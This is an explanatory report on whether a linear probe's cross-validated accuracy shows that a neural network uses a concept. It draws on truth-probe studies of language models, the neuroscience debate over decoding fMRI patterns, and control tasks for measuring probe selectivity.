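# Does the accuracy of a linear probe show that a neural network uses a concept?

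## What is a linear probe, and what does its cross-validated accuracy measure?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of an input from the internal values a neural network computes while processing that input. Researchers train probes to find out, for example, whether the internal state of a language model separates true statements from false ones. Training adjusts only the probe and leaves the network unchanged. If the probe does well on examples that were not in its training data, the property is predictable from the network's internal state. Many researchers have gone further and concluded that the network represents the property or uses it to compute its answers. That may be right in a given case, but the accuracy figure alone does not show it, because of how researchers obtain the figure.

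The name comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached such classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers at many points in a system. According to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, similar work on language had begun a year earlier with classifiers that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors.

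### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

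$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. Because layers add, whatever an early layer writes into the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, whether or not any later layer does anything with it.

In this report, an activation is the vector that a network holds at one layer and one token position. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

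### The probing procedure

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 short statements about 500 cities, one true and one false for each city, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan". *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) popularised statements of this kind, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed them at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The researcher runs each statement through the frozen model and records the activation on the final full stop at one layer, say the twelfth. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can contain information from the whole statement. The researcher now has a table of 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns, with each row labelled 1 for true or 0 for false.

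The probe is usually a logistic regression. It gives each activation $h$ a probability of being true,

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $w$ is a vector of 4,096 weights and $b$ a single constant. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that make the average of $-[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$ over the training statements as small as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. This problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The finished probe answers "true" whenever $w \cdot h + b$ is above zero. In geometric terms it cuts the space of activations in two with a flat boundary, and $w$ points from the false side to the true side. Poulis and colleagues, who centre the activations and drop the constant, call $w$ the truth direction of that layer.

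With 4,097 adjustable numbers and only 1,000 statements, a linear rule can perfectly fit practically any labelling of the training set, even one decided by coin flips. Accuracy on the training statements is therefore useless as evidence. The imbalance can be much worse. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used 100 prompts and activations of 8,192 numbers.

Cross-validation is the standard remedy. The researcher splits the 1,000 statements into five folds of 200, trains a probe on four of them and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until every fold has been the test set once. Each statement is therefore tested once, by a probe that did not train on it. The cross-validated accuracy is the average of the five probes' test accuracies. If the probes get 94, 96, 95, 93 and 97 per cent of their test statements right, it is 95 per cent.

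Information about the test statements can still leak into training. If the true statement about Paris is in a training fold and the false one is in the test fold, the probe has already trained on the topic. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of truth probes in small models, keeps both members of a pair in the same fold for this reason. *Cross-validation*, a guide from the widely used software library scikit-learn, recommends the same for any grouped data. A researcher also leaks test data into training by trying several penalty strengths and keeping the one with the best test score. Jalal-Kamali avoids this with a second round of cross-validation inside each training set.

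### Comparison with chance

On a set of 500 true and 500 false statements, guessing gets 50 per cent. When the classes are unequal, always predicting the larger class scores more than that. Jalal-Kamali's probe predicted whether Llama-3.3-70B would answer a request or ask a clarifying question. The model had asked one on 42 of the 100 prompts, so always predicting "answer" would score 58 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, which makes the chance level 50 per cent again. Another common measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

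Chance also varies from sample to sample, and a permutation test measures by how much. The researcher shuffles the labels, reruns the whole procedure, and does this $B$ times. If $A_{\text{obs}}$ is the real score and $A_b$ the score on the $b$-th shuffle, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : A_b \ge A_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If none of 200 shuffled runs reaches the real score, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Each shuffled run has to repeat every choice the researcher made. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports the best of 29 layers. The best of 29 useless layers would also look better than chance, so each shuffled run also uses its best layer.

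Passing such a test doesn't require high accuracy. According to the scikit-learn documentation, permutation tests give low p-values even when the data have only weak structure, and an accuracy of 54 per cent on 1,000 balanced statements might well pass. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, every probed layer from the fourth onward beat its shuffled baseline, while balanced accuracy ranged from 0.63 at layer 0 to a peak of 0.87. A concept is usually called decodable when a probe predicts it better than chance on held-out data, so the term can apply at an accuracy of 0.63 as well as at 0.87.

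### What held-out accuracy guarantees

The 95 per cent in the example supports the prediction that a probe fitted in this way will label about 95 per cent of new statements correctly, provided that they come from the same source as the old ones. It also rules out memorised training items and, with the permutation test, luck as explanations for the accuracy.

Cross-validated accuracy describes the training procedure better than it describes any one probe. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for least-squares regression that cross-validation estimates the average error of rules fitted to many samples from the same population. Given the inputs, the estimate carries no information about whether a particular fitted rule is better or worse than average. The proof does not cover logistic regression, but the caution matters for probing because researchers often interpret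 one particular $w$. The usual error bars are also too narrow, because the folds share training data. In a simulated logistic regression with 90 observations and 1,000 features, proportions familiar from probing, Bates and colleagues found that intervals meant to miss the true error 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time.

Cross-validated accuracy doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on statements from a different source. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and got near-perfect scores on held-out statements from layer 4 onward. They then applied the same probes to negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The AUROC fell to about 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning the probes ranked false statements above true ones. The problem went away in the middle layers. Held-out accuracy on plain statements was nearly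 perfect in both groups of layers, so it couldn't be used to predict where the probes would fail on negated statements.

The cross-validated accuracy also doesn't measure what later layers do. The researcher in the example recorded activations at layer 12 and never looked at the model's output, so deleting layers 13 to 32 would not change the accuracy. Barez and colleagues make the related point that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

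### The form of information, not its amount

It is tempting to describe a successful probe as the discovery that a network "contains" some information. A theorem from information theory shows why this says less than it seems to. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ between two quantities is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let $Y$ be the label, $X$ the text and $H$ the activations that the network computes from the text. Since $H$ depends on $Y$ only by way of $X$, the data-processing inequality gives

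$$I(Y;H) \le I(Y;X).$$

No layer can hold more information about the label than the text does. In the example, the label carries one bit of information, and the text determines it because Paris either is in France or is not, so the whole bit is present before the first layer runs.

A single token position can gain information because attention brings it in from other positions. The vector for the final full stop starts out the same in all 1,000 statements and becomes useful to a probe only after information about the city and the country reaches it. But that information was already at other positions in the network's input, and the total information in the activations at all positions can only stay the same or fall from layer to layer.

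The layers of a network can make information easier for a linear rule to use, even though they cannot add any. In ResNet-50, a network trained to classify photographs, Alain and Bengio found that the error of their probes fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block they probed, although the information about the right class cannot have grown. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same file as rows of digits. Both contain the same information, but a person on the savannah could act in time only on the photograph. Similarly, an equation such as "37 + 15 = 52" contains everything needed to tell whether it is true, yet Poulis and colleagues got an AUROC of only about 0.65 on one-step sums like this from Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, and clear separation only much later in the network. So a low score does not show that information is missing. A rise in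 the score across layers is decent evidence that the network has processed its input, though it need not have learned that processing. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8 per cent to 2 per cent.

A high score therefore means little until we know how well a classifier can do from the input alone, without the network. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes models for information about who wrote a text, compares its probes with classifiers that use only the text: counts of short character and word sequences, 14 surface statistics such as length and punctuation, and the average of the input vectors before any processing. Jalal-Kamali's probe scored 0.87 on a large model, and an identical probe scored 0.72 on a much smaller model that had never produced the responses in question. The smaller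 model's score was possible because some prompts are more ambiguous than others, a difference that any competent model encodes. Only the margin of about 14 points could reflect something particular to the large model, and Jalal-Kamali allows that part of it may come from the large model representing the same prompt in more detail.

### Use, and four claims behind one number

People also want to draw a stronger conclusion from probes, that the network uses the concept. A network uses a concept at a given place if changing only the concept's encoding there changes the output in the way the concept should. Suppose the model has to answer whether the statement about Paris is correct, and someone alters the activation at layer 12 so that it encodes "false" but still encodes the same city, country and grammar. If the answer went from "yes" to "no", the model would be using the concept of truth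 at that place. If the answer turned to gibberish, the alteration would have affected more than the encoding of truth. If the answer stayed the same, the model would not depend on that encoding at that place, though it might have another copy elsewhere.

Set beside this definition, a statement like "the probe reaches 95 per cent, so the model uses truth" contains four separate claims:

1. The label is predictable from the activations, on new items of the same kind.
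2. The network supplies the solution, and the probe only reads it off. This would be false if the activations merely identified the city and the country, and the probe had learned from its 800 training labels which go together.
3. The probe reads the concept that the researcher named, and not a confound, a feature that varies with the label in this dataset. A probe that tracked whether the city belongs to the country would be perfect on plain statements and exactly backwards on negated ones, which is the pattern that Poulis and colleagues saw in the early layers.
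4. The model's output depends on the concept, which is use in the sense above.

Cross-validation tests only whether a probe can predict the concept from the network's activations. Researchers have developed control tasks with random labels to check how much a probe can learn by itself, and better datasets can expose confounds, but to get evidence about whether the network uses the concept, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. Belinkov attributes the difficulty to how probing studies are designed. Researchers train the network for its own task and then separately train the probe on the network's activations, so nothing ties the probe's success to the network's predictions. He says early work largely assumed the two were connected. Linear probes appealed to researchers partly because they expected a simple classifier to find the features a network uses, whereas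 a complex one might infer features that the network does not use. A probe's simplicity limits what it can learn by itself, but does not affect which information the network's later layers use. Neuroscientists had already encountered this problem when they decoded brain scans.

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) measured how often decodability and use differ in two-digit addition and multiplication in three language models. They tested whether a concept is decodable, whether its activations form a specific geometric shape, whether that shape belongs to the concept or to a related one, and whether the output depends on it. The third test matters in arithmetic because related concepts can be hard to separate. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for that digit can succeed by reading the product 21. Counting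 each combination of model, task, layer and concept as a case, they found the concept decodable in 89 per cent of 1,620 cases, meaning that average activations differed between its values more than chance allows. They could apply the test for related concepts to 1,330 cases, some of them repeats with rescaled or otherwise adjusted activations, and 46 of these met all four criteria. Kumar and colleagues call that count conservative because a case has to clear every threshold. The definition of use also doesn't require a specific geometric shape.

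## Why did neuroscientists conclude that decoding does not show what the brain uses?

Neuroscientists were training linear classifiers on brain scans more than ten years before Alain and Bengio applied them to image-recognition networks. Many took high accuracy to show what the brain represents. Critics replied that a classifier may succeed by using signals that the rest of the brain does not use, and the dispute came to depend on how closely a linear classifier resembles a neuron.

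### Decoding a brain scan

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons with a delay of a few seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and produces one number per voxel at each time step. A voxel 3 millimetres across in the visual cortex contains around 40,000 neurons, according to de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*

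Older analyses averaged all the voxels in a region and compared the averages between conditions. Multivariate pattern analysis, or neural decoding, keeps the voxels separate. For example, a volunteer might look at stripes that tilt left on some trials and right on others. Each trial yields a vector with one number per voxel, and the researcher trains and cross-validates a linear classifier on these vectors, as with a probe. The method can detect differences that averaging hides. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) gives the example of a 2001 study in which James Haxby and colleagues could still tell from visual areas that a volunteer was looking at a face after they left out the one area that researchers thought specialised in faces.

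### The decoder's dictum

When a classifier could decode information from patterns of neural activity, researchers often took this as strong evidence about what those patterns represent. Ritchie and colleagues called this inference the "decoder's dictum". They use "representation" to mean an internal state that carries information and has a function in the system because of that information. A claim about what neural activity represents is therefore partly a claim about what the brain uses.

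Ritchie and colleagues list papers that infer what the brain uses from what can be decoded, several of them by people who developed the methods. The list answers a common objection that no competent scientist makes this inference. Another example is *The coding of color, motion, and their conjunction* (2009), in which Seymour, Clifford and colleagues showed volunteers red and green dots rotating in different directions. A classifier could decode from early visual cortex which colour went with which direction, and they took this to indicate "an explicit coding of conjunctions" there.

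Papers seldom explained why decoding should be evidence of representation, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstructed the reasoning. It starts from two premises that few people would dispute. The first is that if a classifier can tell apart the patterns for two conditions, information about the conditions is latent in the patterns. The second is that if the brain encodes something in a pattern for later use, there must be some way to decode it, or it would not be a code. These premises don't yet support the dictum, which infers representation from decodability, because the second premise only supports the reverse inference.

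A third premise is that a representation is information in a format that other cells can easily use. The cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain already hold all the visual information the brain can act on, for the same reason that a text holds all the information about its label that a language model can extract. On this view, later processing puts that information into a usable format.

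The last premise is that if a linear classifier can decode information from a brain region, the information is there in a format the brain can use. In a simple model, a neuron adds up its inputs with different weights and fires if the total is high enough. A linear classifier does the same arithmetic. So if a linear classifier can decode the stripes' orientation from a region, a neuron that received the same signals with the same weights could do so too.

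### The case for linear readability

Some neuroscientists have defended the last premise. Ritchie and colleagues quote a 2013 paper by Kriegeskorte and Kievit that defines a property as explicitly represented if it can be read out with a linear combination of the neurons' activities. In 2010, Misaki and colleagues wrote that linearly decodable information is "directly available", since a single unit receiving the pattern could extract it in one step.

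Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) give a more qualified version of the argument in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*. A linear decoder will miss information in a complicated format, which they consider an advantage because success then reveals something about the format. For example, any two pictures produce different patterns in the retina, but the patterns for cats and dogs are so mixed together there that a flat boundary can't separate the two categories. If a linear classifier trained on a later visual area can sort new cats from new dogs, the visual system has substantially transformed the signal between the retina and that area. The test pictures must show different animals from the training pictures. A classifier tested on new scans of the same pictures would succeed even on the retina, because it has one weight for every measured response and can fit a particular set of pictures.

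This is a good argument that linear decodability is informative, and a similar argument supports treating a rise in probe accuracy across a network's layers as informative. But the argument is about what a downstream neuron could read. Kriegeskorte and Douglas write only that downstream neurons might use the information, and they warn that decoders are not in general models of how the brain processes it. Their position therefore doesn't imply that the brain uses decodable information. They disagree with Ritchie and colleagues about whether linear decoding shows even that the information is usable.

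### Why a linear classifier is a poor stand-in

Nobody defended the dictum for nonlinear classifiers. A powerful enough one could decode almost any feature implicit in a region, including features that no other part of the brain could extract. Researchers used only linear classifiers because they expected them to be too weak to do this.

Ritchie and colleagues think linear classifiers are too powerful for their success to show what the brain uses. They call these classifiers "informationally greedy" because training finds whatever weighted combination of voxels separates the conditions, whether or not those differences affect other brain areas. To illustrate how little a linear rule needs, they mention that linear decision rules can perform surprisingly well with more or less arbitrary weights, and that in one simulation a classifier reliably decoded a signal that involved no pattern across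 voxels. A classifier can therefore have the same form as a neuron and still depend on signals that no neuron uses.

Anatomy gives a more concrete reason to doubt that the brain uses what a classifier decodes. The primary visual cortex, V1, sends much of its output to a neighbouring area, V2. De-Wit and colleagues point out that a V2 neuron receives input from only a small patch of V1, while a classifier often combines voxels from all of it. A V2 neuron lacks the connections it would need to apply such a classifier's weights. Neurons in later areas draw on more of the visual field, so some of them might be able to combine the signals this way, but researchers would have to find them.

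De-Wit and colleagues describe the general mistake as treating the experimenter, rather than the cortex, as the receiver of a signal. V1 is laid out as a map, in which neighbouring points on the retina correspond to neighbouring points on the cortex. An experimenter can use the map to tell where an object is, but a neuron elsewhere in the brain that receives signals from V1 has no obvious way to detect where in V1 they came from. Researchers could reconstruct the V1 map of DF, a patient with brain damage, yet DF was severely impaired at judging where objects were in relation to each other.

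### Orientation and motion in the visual cortex

V1 is a good test of the dictum because recordings from single neurons have shown much of what V1 encodes. Many of its neurons respond to edges at a particular orientation, and neurons with similar preferences sit together in columns. Linear classifiers can decode orientation from scans of V1, which seems to support the dictum.

Nobody is sure why orientation can be decoded from V1. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the orientation columns in humans are about 2 millimetres in scale and a typical voxel is larger, so each voxel should contain a mixture of preferences and respond about equally to every orientation. One explanation is that voxels sample the columns unevenly, which leaves small biases that a classifier can combine. Another is that the biases come from the large-scale map of the visual field, and a third is that the classifier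 picks up activity caused by the edges of the stimulus. The classifier depends on the columns only if the first explanation is right. So although V1 certainly represents orientation, successful decoding doesn't establish that the classifier and the brain use the same signal.

A researcher who used decoding accuracy to find the brain area that specialises in motion would pick the wrong one. The specialised area is V5, also called MT+. *Motion Direction Biases and Decoding in Human Visual Cortex* (Wang, Merriam and colleagues, 2014) reports that about 85 per cent of neurons in the corresponding area in monkeys respond selectively to direction, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in V1. Yet several groups found that classifiers decode motion better from V1. In the experiment with coloured dots by Seymour and colleagues, accuracy was 86 per cent in V1 and 65 per cent in V5/MT+.

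To find out why, Wang and colleagues showed volunteers dots that drifted in one of eight directions inside a ring-shaped window on a screen. Voxels for the outer edge of the ring responded most to inward motion, and voxels for the inner edge responded most to outward motion. In both cases the preferred direction pointed away from the nearest edge and into the window. To check whether these parts of V1 simply preferred motion towards or away from the centre of gaze, the researchers replaced the ring with two circular windows, one on each side of that point. The preferences changed with the windows, and responses were strongest at whichever edge the motion started from. A voxel's apparent preference for a direction therefore depended on where the experimenters had put the edge.

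This bias predicted how well the classifier did. It was present in V1 and the two areas after it but not evident in V5/MT+, which explains the puzzling ranking. Wang and colleagues conclude that decoding motion from fMRI has "little or no dependence" on how direction-selective neurons are organised. The classifier predicted the direction of motion on held-out trials by using a side effect of the way the stimulus was framed.

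The motion results also count against applying the dictum only to the regions where decoding works best. Ritchie and colleagues add that such a rule would wrongly treat poor decoding as evidence that a region lacks the information. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System*, compared fMRI with recordings from individual neurons in areas of the monkey brain that respond to faces. Both methods revealed which way a face was pointing. Neurons in the more forward areas also carried strong information about whose face it was, but the classifier could not recover it from the fMRI data. Dubois and colleagues attribute this failure to the fact that neurons with similar responses to identity cluster only weakly, so the differences largely cancel out within a voxel.

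### Correct and incorrect answers

None of these experiments tested whether a decodable pattern contributes to what a person does. In *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) looked for evidence of this in people's mistakes. Volunteers in a scanner had to tell apart shapes from different categories, and sometimes got it wrong. The researchers examined retinotopic cortex, the early visual areas that form maps of the visual field, and the lateral occipital cortex (LOC), a later area that responds to the shape of objects. They reasoned that if people's answers depend on the category information in a region, that information should be stronger on trials they get right.

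Activity patterns in both the lateral occipital complex (LOC) and retinotopic cortex contained information about category. The pattern was stronger on correct than on incorrect trials only in the LOC. Ritchie and colleagues report that category could be decoded from the LOC on correct trials but not on incorrect ones. Williams and colleagues concluded that the brain reads out only some spatial patterns during the task.

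The comparison is a clear improvement over reporting only decodability, which would have treated the two regions alike, but it is still a correlation. A lapse of attention might weaken the pattern in the LOC and separately cause a wrong answer. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard point out in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* that people also make errors because they are confused or press the wrong button.

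The negative result for retinotopic cortex is harder to interpret. Most visual information reaches the LOC through the early visual areas, so something in them must contribute to the answer. De-Wit and colleagues ask whether the decodable patterns there are a by-product of how neurons cluster or whether later areas use them to construct a representation of shape. If later areas do use them, the patterns could still be equally strong on every trial, with the errors arising later. The finding is therefore good evidence that the patterns in the LOC and retinotopic cortex relate differently to behaviour, but weaker evidence that the brain doesn't use the retinotopic ones.

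### Why predicting behaviour is not enough

Some studies link decoding to behaviour more closely than this. Ritchie and colleagues describe one in which Philiastides and Sajda recorded people's brain signals with electrodes on the scalp while they made a perceptual judgement. The curve for how accurately people made the judgement did not differ significantly from the curve for how accurately a classifier made it from their brain signals. Ritchie and colleagues accept such results as evidence that the brain may use decodable information, but they don't think this evidence is enough to establish what a region represents.

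Their main example is again V1, which encodes simple features such as brightness and orientation. Activity in V1 can predict whether someone is experiencing a visual illusion, and the effects of expectation on V1 can predict how well people do on a task. They think this is because early processing influences the later processing that determines behaviour, not because V1 represents the higher-level feature a classifier decodes there. More generally, a region may carry information that reliably correlates with the information behind a decision, but in a format the brain would have to transform before using it. A classifier trained on that region could still predict the person's choices very well.

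They propose using a psychological model of how people make the judgement as the stand-in, instead of a classifier. Psychologists have long modelled judgements as distances in a space of stimuli. Researchers can test the format of the information by checking whether the distances between activity patterns relate to details of behaviour as such a model predicts. In one study that they cite, researchers compared people's ratings of how similar various animals and objects were with the similarity of the brain patterns. The brain patterns that matched the ratings fell along a continuum from less to more animate, with no sharp divide between living things and objects. Other studies measured how far each pattern lay from a classifier's boundary. People responded faster when the pattern lay further away, as expected if that distance reflects the strength of the evidence.

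This is a harder test than accuracy. A side effect like the one at the edge of Wang's windows could separate two conditions perfectly, but we would have little reason to expect it to reproduce people's reaction times. Ritchie and colleagues say the existing results don't settle what any region represents. Also, a faithful copy of the pattern behind a decision would pass the test even if nothing depended on the copy.

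For this reason, de-Wit and colleagues want experiments that test cause and effect. These are difficult in the brain. Magnetic stimulation through the skull can disrupt a region, but it usually disrupts every aspect of the region's activity at once, so a change in behaviour shows that the region matters without showing which signal does. They describe one experiment that came closer, in which researchers recorded from V1 and from V4, a later visual area, and then stimulated each. Inducing high-frequency activity in V1 increased activity in V4, while inducing low-frequency activity in V4 increased activity in V1. This identified a kind of signal and an area that responds to it, but did not show that a particular pattern carries a particular concept.

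### Later positions

Critics questioned the inference before it was called the "decoder's dictum". Anderson and Oates (2010) argued in *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* that the method does not reliably show what information the brain uses during a task, or where. Later critics differ mainly in how useful they think decoding still is.

In *What Decoding Can't Do*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf argues that many studies draw functional inferences from evidence that supports only predictive ones. In a predictive inference, brain activity is only a sign that a mental process is occurring, as a substance in the blood can be a sign of a disease without causing it. In a functional inference, the activity is supposed to carry out the process. One study decoded whether people had received a reward or a penalty from 30 per cent of all voxels, spread over nearly every major division of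 the brain. That may be useful for prediction, but it would be odd to conclude that all those places function to process rewards. More fundamentally, Weiskopf objects that classifiers don't track causes, since they work equally well whether the activity causes the thing they predict or results from it.

Gessell and colleagues are more sceptical and doubt that decoding can support claims about representation at all. In their main thought experiment, a neuroscientist trains a classifier to distinguish brain responses to pictures of living and non-living things. A second neuroscientist finds the data without the labels and notices that the pictures also divide into small and large things. By coincidence, all the living things are small and all the non-living things are large. A classifier for size is exactly as accurate on the same responses as the classifier for life, so accuracy gives no reason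 to prefer either description.

A new experiment with large animals and small objects would separate these two categories. Gessell and colleagues agree with this approach, but say that some other category could always correlate with the new labels. They are right, though hardly any experiment on categories could rule that out. They also make a more practical point, that a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs doesn't need what the two have in common, such as being alive. It might confidently label a teddy bear a dog because teddy bears look friendly, and have to guess about a rabbit. The boundary it learns reflects the differences between cats and dogs in the training data, which may be a small part of what the brain encodes about either animal.

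### What carries over to language models

Decoding information from a language model does not show that the model uses it, just as with a brain. A probe on a model's activations, like a classifier on voxels, can use any pattern that helps it predict the label, and each activation contains thousands of numbers. The probe can succeed because of a side effect of how the researcher wrote the prompts, much as the classifiers for motion succeeded because of the edge of a window. Researchers can also make a comparison like that of Williams and colleagues by checking whether a probe does better on questions that the model answers correctly, but the result would be open to the same doubts about common causes.

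The measurement problems mostly disappear in a neural network. A researcher can record every number in an activation exactly, without relying on blood flow or averaging over 40,000 neurons, so there is no puzzle like the one about how voxels reveal orientation. A probe can't fail because of blurred recordings, as decoding did in the monkeys' face areas, but it may still miss information that is in a nonlinear format or at another layer or token position.

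The idea of the classifier as a stand-in also fits a transformer better than it fits a brain. Apart from the rescaling step, attention modules and MLPs begin by taking weighted sums of the numbers in an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, each unit in the first stage of an MLP has a weight for all 4,096 numbers, so it isn't confined to a small patch as a V2 neuron is. If a linear probe can decode a concept at some layer, a unit in the next layer could in principle compute nearly the same sum. It is therefore reasonable to say that linearly decodable information is available to the rest of the network. But training has already fixed the network's weights, and the probe's accuracy is no evidence that any of them resemble the probe's.

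The largest difference is that researchers can directly change a model's activations. They can run the same prompt twice, alter one activation at one layer in the second run, and attribute any difference in the output to that alteration. No neuroscientist can repeat a trial with a person's brain in exactly the same state, or rewrite one pattern in V1 while leaving the rest of the brain unchanged. With language models, researchers can therefore run the causal test that de-Wit and colleagues asked for, although they still have to find an alteration that changes the encoding of one concept without disturbing others.

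## Could the probe have learned the concept by itself?

A probe can label new examples correctly even if the network has done little of the computation needed to identify the concept. If the activations describe the input in enough detail, the probe may learn the concept from its own training labels. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Kamitani and Tong were the first neuroscientists to warn that a nonlinear decoder's results may reflect the properties of the algorithm instead of what the neurons respond to.

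For example, suppose a language model's activation separately encodes whether a statement contains "not" and whether the statement would be true without it. The truth of the whole statement depends on both, because "not" reverses it. No flat boundary through these two features separates true statements from false ones, but a probe with a hidden layer could learn to combine them. It would then be right about new statements even if the network itself never combined the features.

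A linear probe couldn't do this, but even a linear model can translate one code into another. In *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations*, Popov, Ostarek and Tenison (2018) wrote the numbers from 0 to 99,999 in binary and treated the 17 binary digits as if they were voxels. They trained a linear regression to predict these digits from each number's five decimal digits. For each of 10,000 held-out numbers, they ranked all 10,000 binary patterns by their similarity to the prediction. On average, the right pattern ranked above about 70 per cent of the others, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The regression could do this because the two codes are systematically related, even though binary numbers don't contain decimal digits. The first of the 17 binary digits is 1 whenever the number is at least 65,536, so the first decimal digit is nearly always enough to determine it.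 The regression had learned part of the conversion, so its success did not show that the binary code is built from decimal features.

### Random labels in high dimensions

A linear probe with thousands of weights can also memorise arbitrary training labels, and the reason is simple algebra. Take $N$ activations of $d$ numbers each, with $N$ no larger than $d$, and suppose they are in general position, which here means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Stack them as the rows of a matrix $A$ and write the labels, $+1$ or $-1$, as a vector $y$. The equation

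$$A w = y$$

then has a solution for every possible $y$, because $N$ independent equations with at least $N$ unknowns always have one. The solution $w$ puts every training example on the correct side of the boundary. With 2,000 statements and activations of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can therefore fit 2,000 coin flips perfectly. Adding examples removes this ability only gradually. A counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that half of all labellings are still linearly separable when there are twice as many examples as dimensions, which would be 8,192 statements here.

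Cross-validation detects this kind of memorisation if each example's label is set by a separate coin flip, because the training labels then contain no information about the test labels. But if a probe memorises an arbitrary rule that also applies to the test examples, neither cross-validation nor a permutation test detects it.

### Control tasks and probe selectivity

Hewitt and Liang built a task with such a rule in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They were studying probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, each distinct word gets one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. For example, "run" might be tagged as an adjective and "the" as a past-tense verb.

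A probe can only solve this task by identifying the word from the activation and recalling the tag it memorised for that word. This works on held-out sentences too, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. The highest score a probe can expect is the share of test words that it met in training, plus some lucky guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang define the selectivity of a probe as

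$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They obtained these results on ELMo's first layer, in per cent for accuracy and percentage points for selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
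| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes did about equally well on the real tags, so their accuracy did not show that the larger nonlinear ones could learn a meaningless labelling almost as well as a real one. The linear probe was much more selective, but its 71.2 per cent accuracy on meaningless labels is still high. The training set had about 950,000 words and each word's activations had only 1,024 numbers, so the probe was far from able to fit every possible labelling. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a classifier during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably make the nonlinear ones more selective, whereas shrinking their hidden layer did.

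The probes' mistakes suggest that a nonlinear probe can also construct a category. In names like "Environmental Systems Co.", the nonlinear probe, which had a hidden layer, often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe found signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and combined them. That would be the same process as in the example with "not", but with a wrong result.

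Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). One explanation is that the probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer and guesses the part of speech from that.

This explanation also points to a weakness of control tasks. A control score depends partly on the network, because the probe can look up a memorised tag only if the activation reveals the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The probe reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the same paper had shown the opposite. The paper therefore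 questions whether activations really contain no information about a random task, and whether the whole control score should be attributed to the probe.

### Control tasks for current models

Control tasks are easiest to design for properties of single words. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences, which include truth. For these, the researcher has to attach the random labels to something other than words, and it must appear in both the training and the test data.

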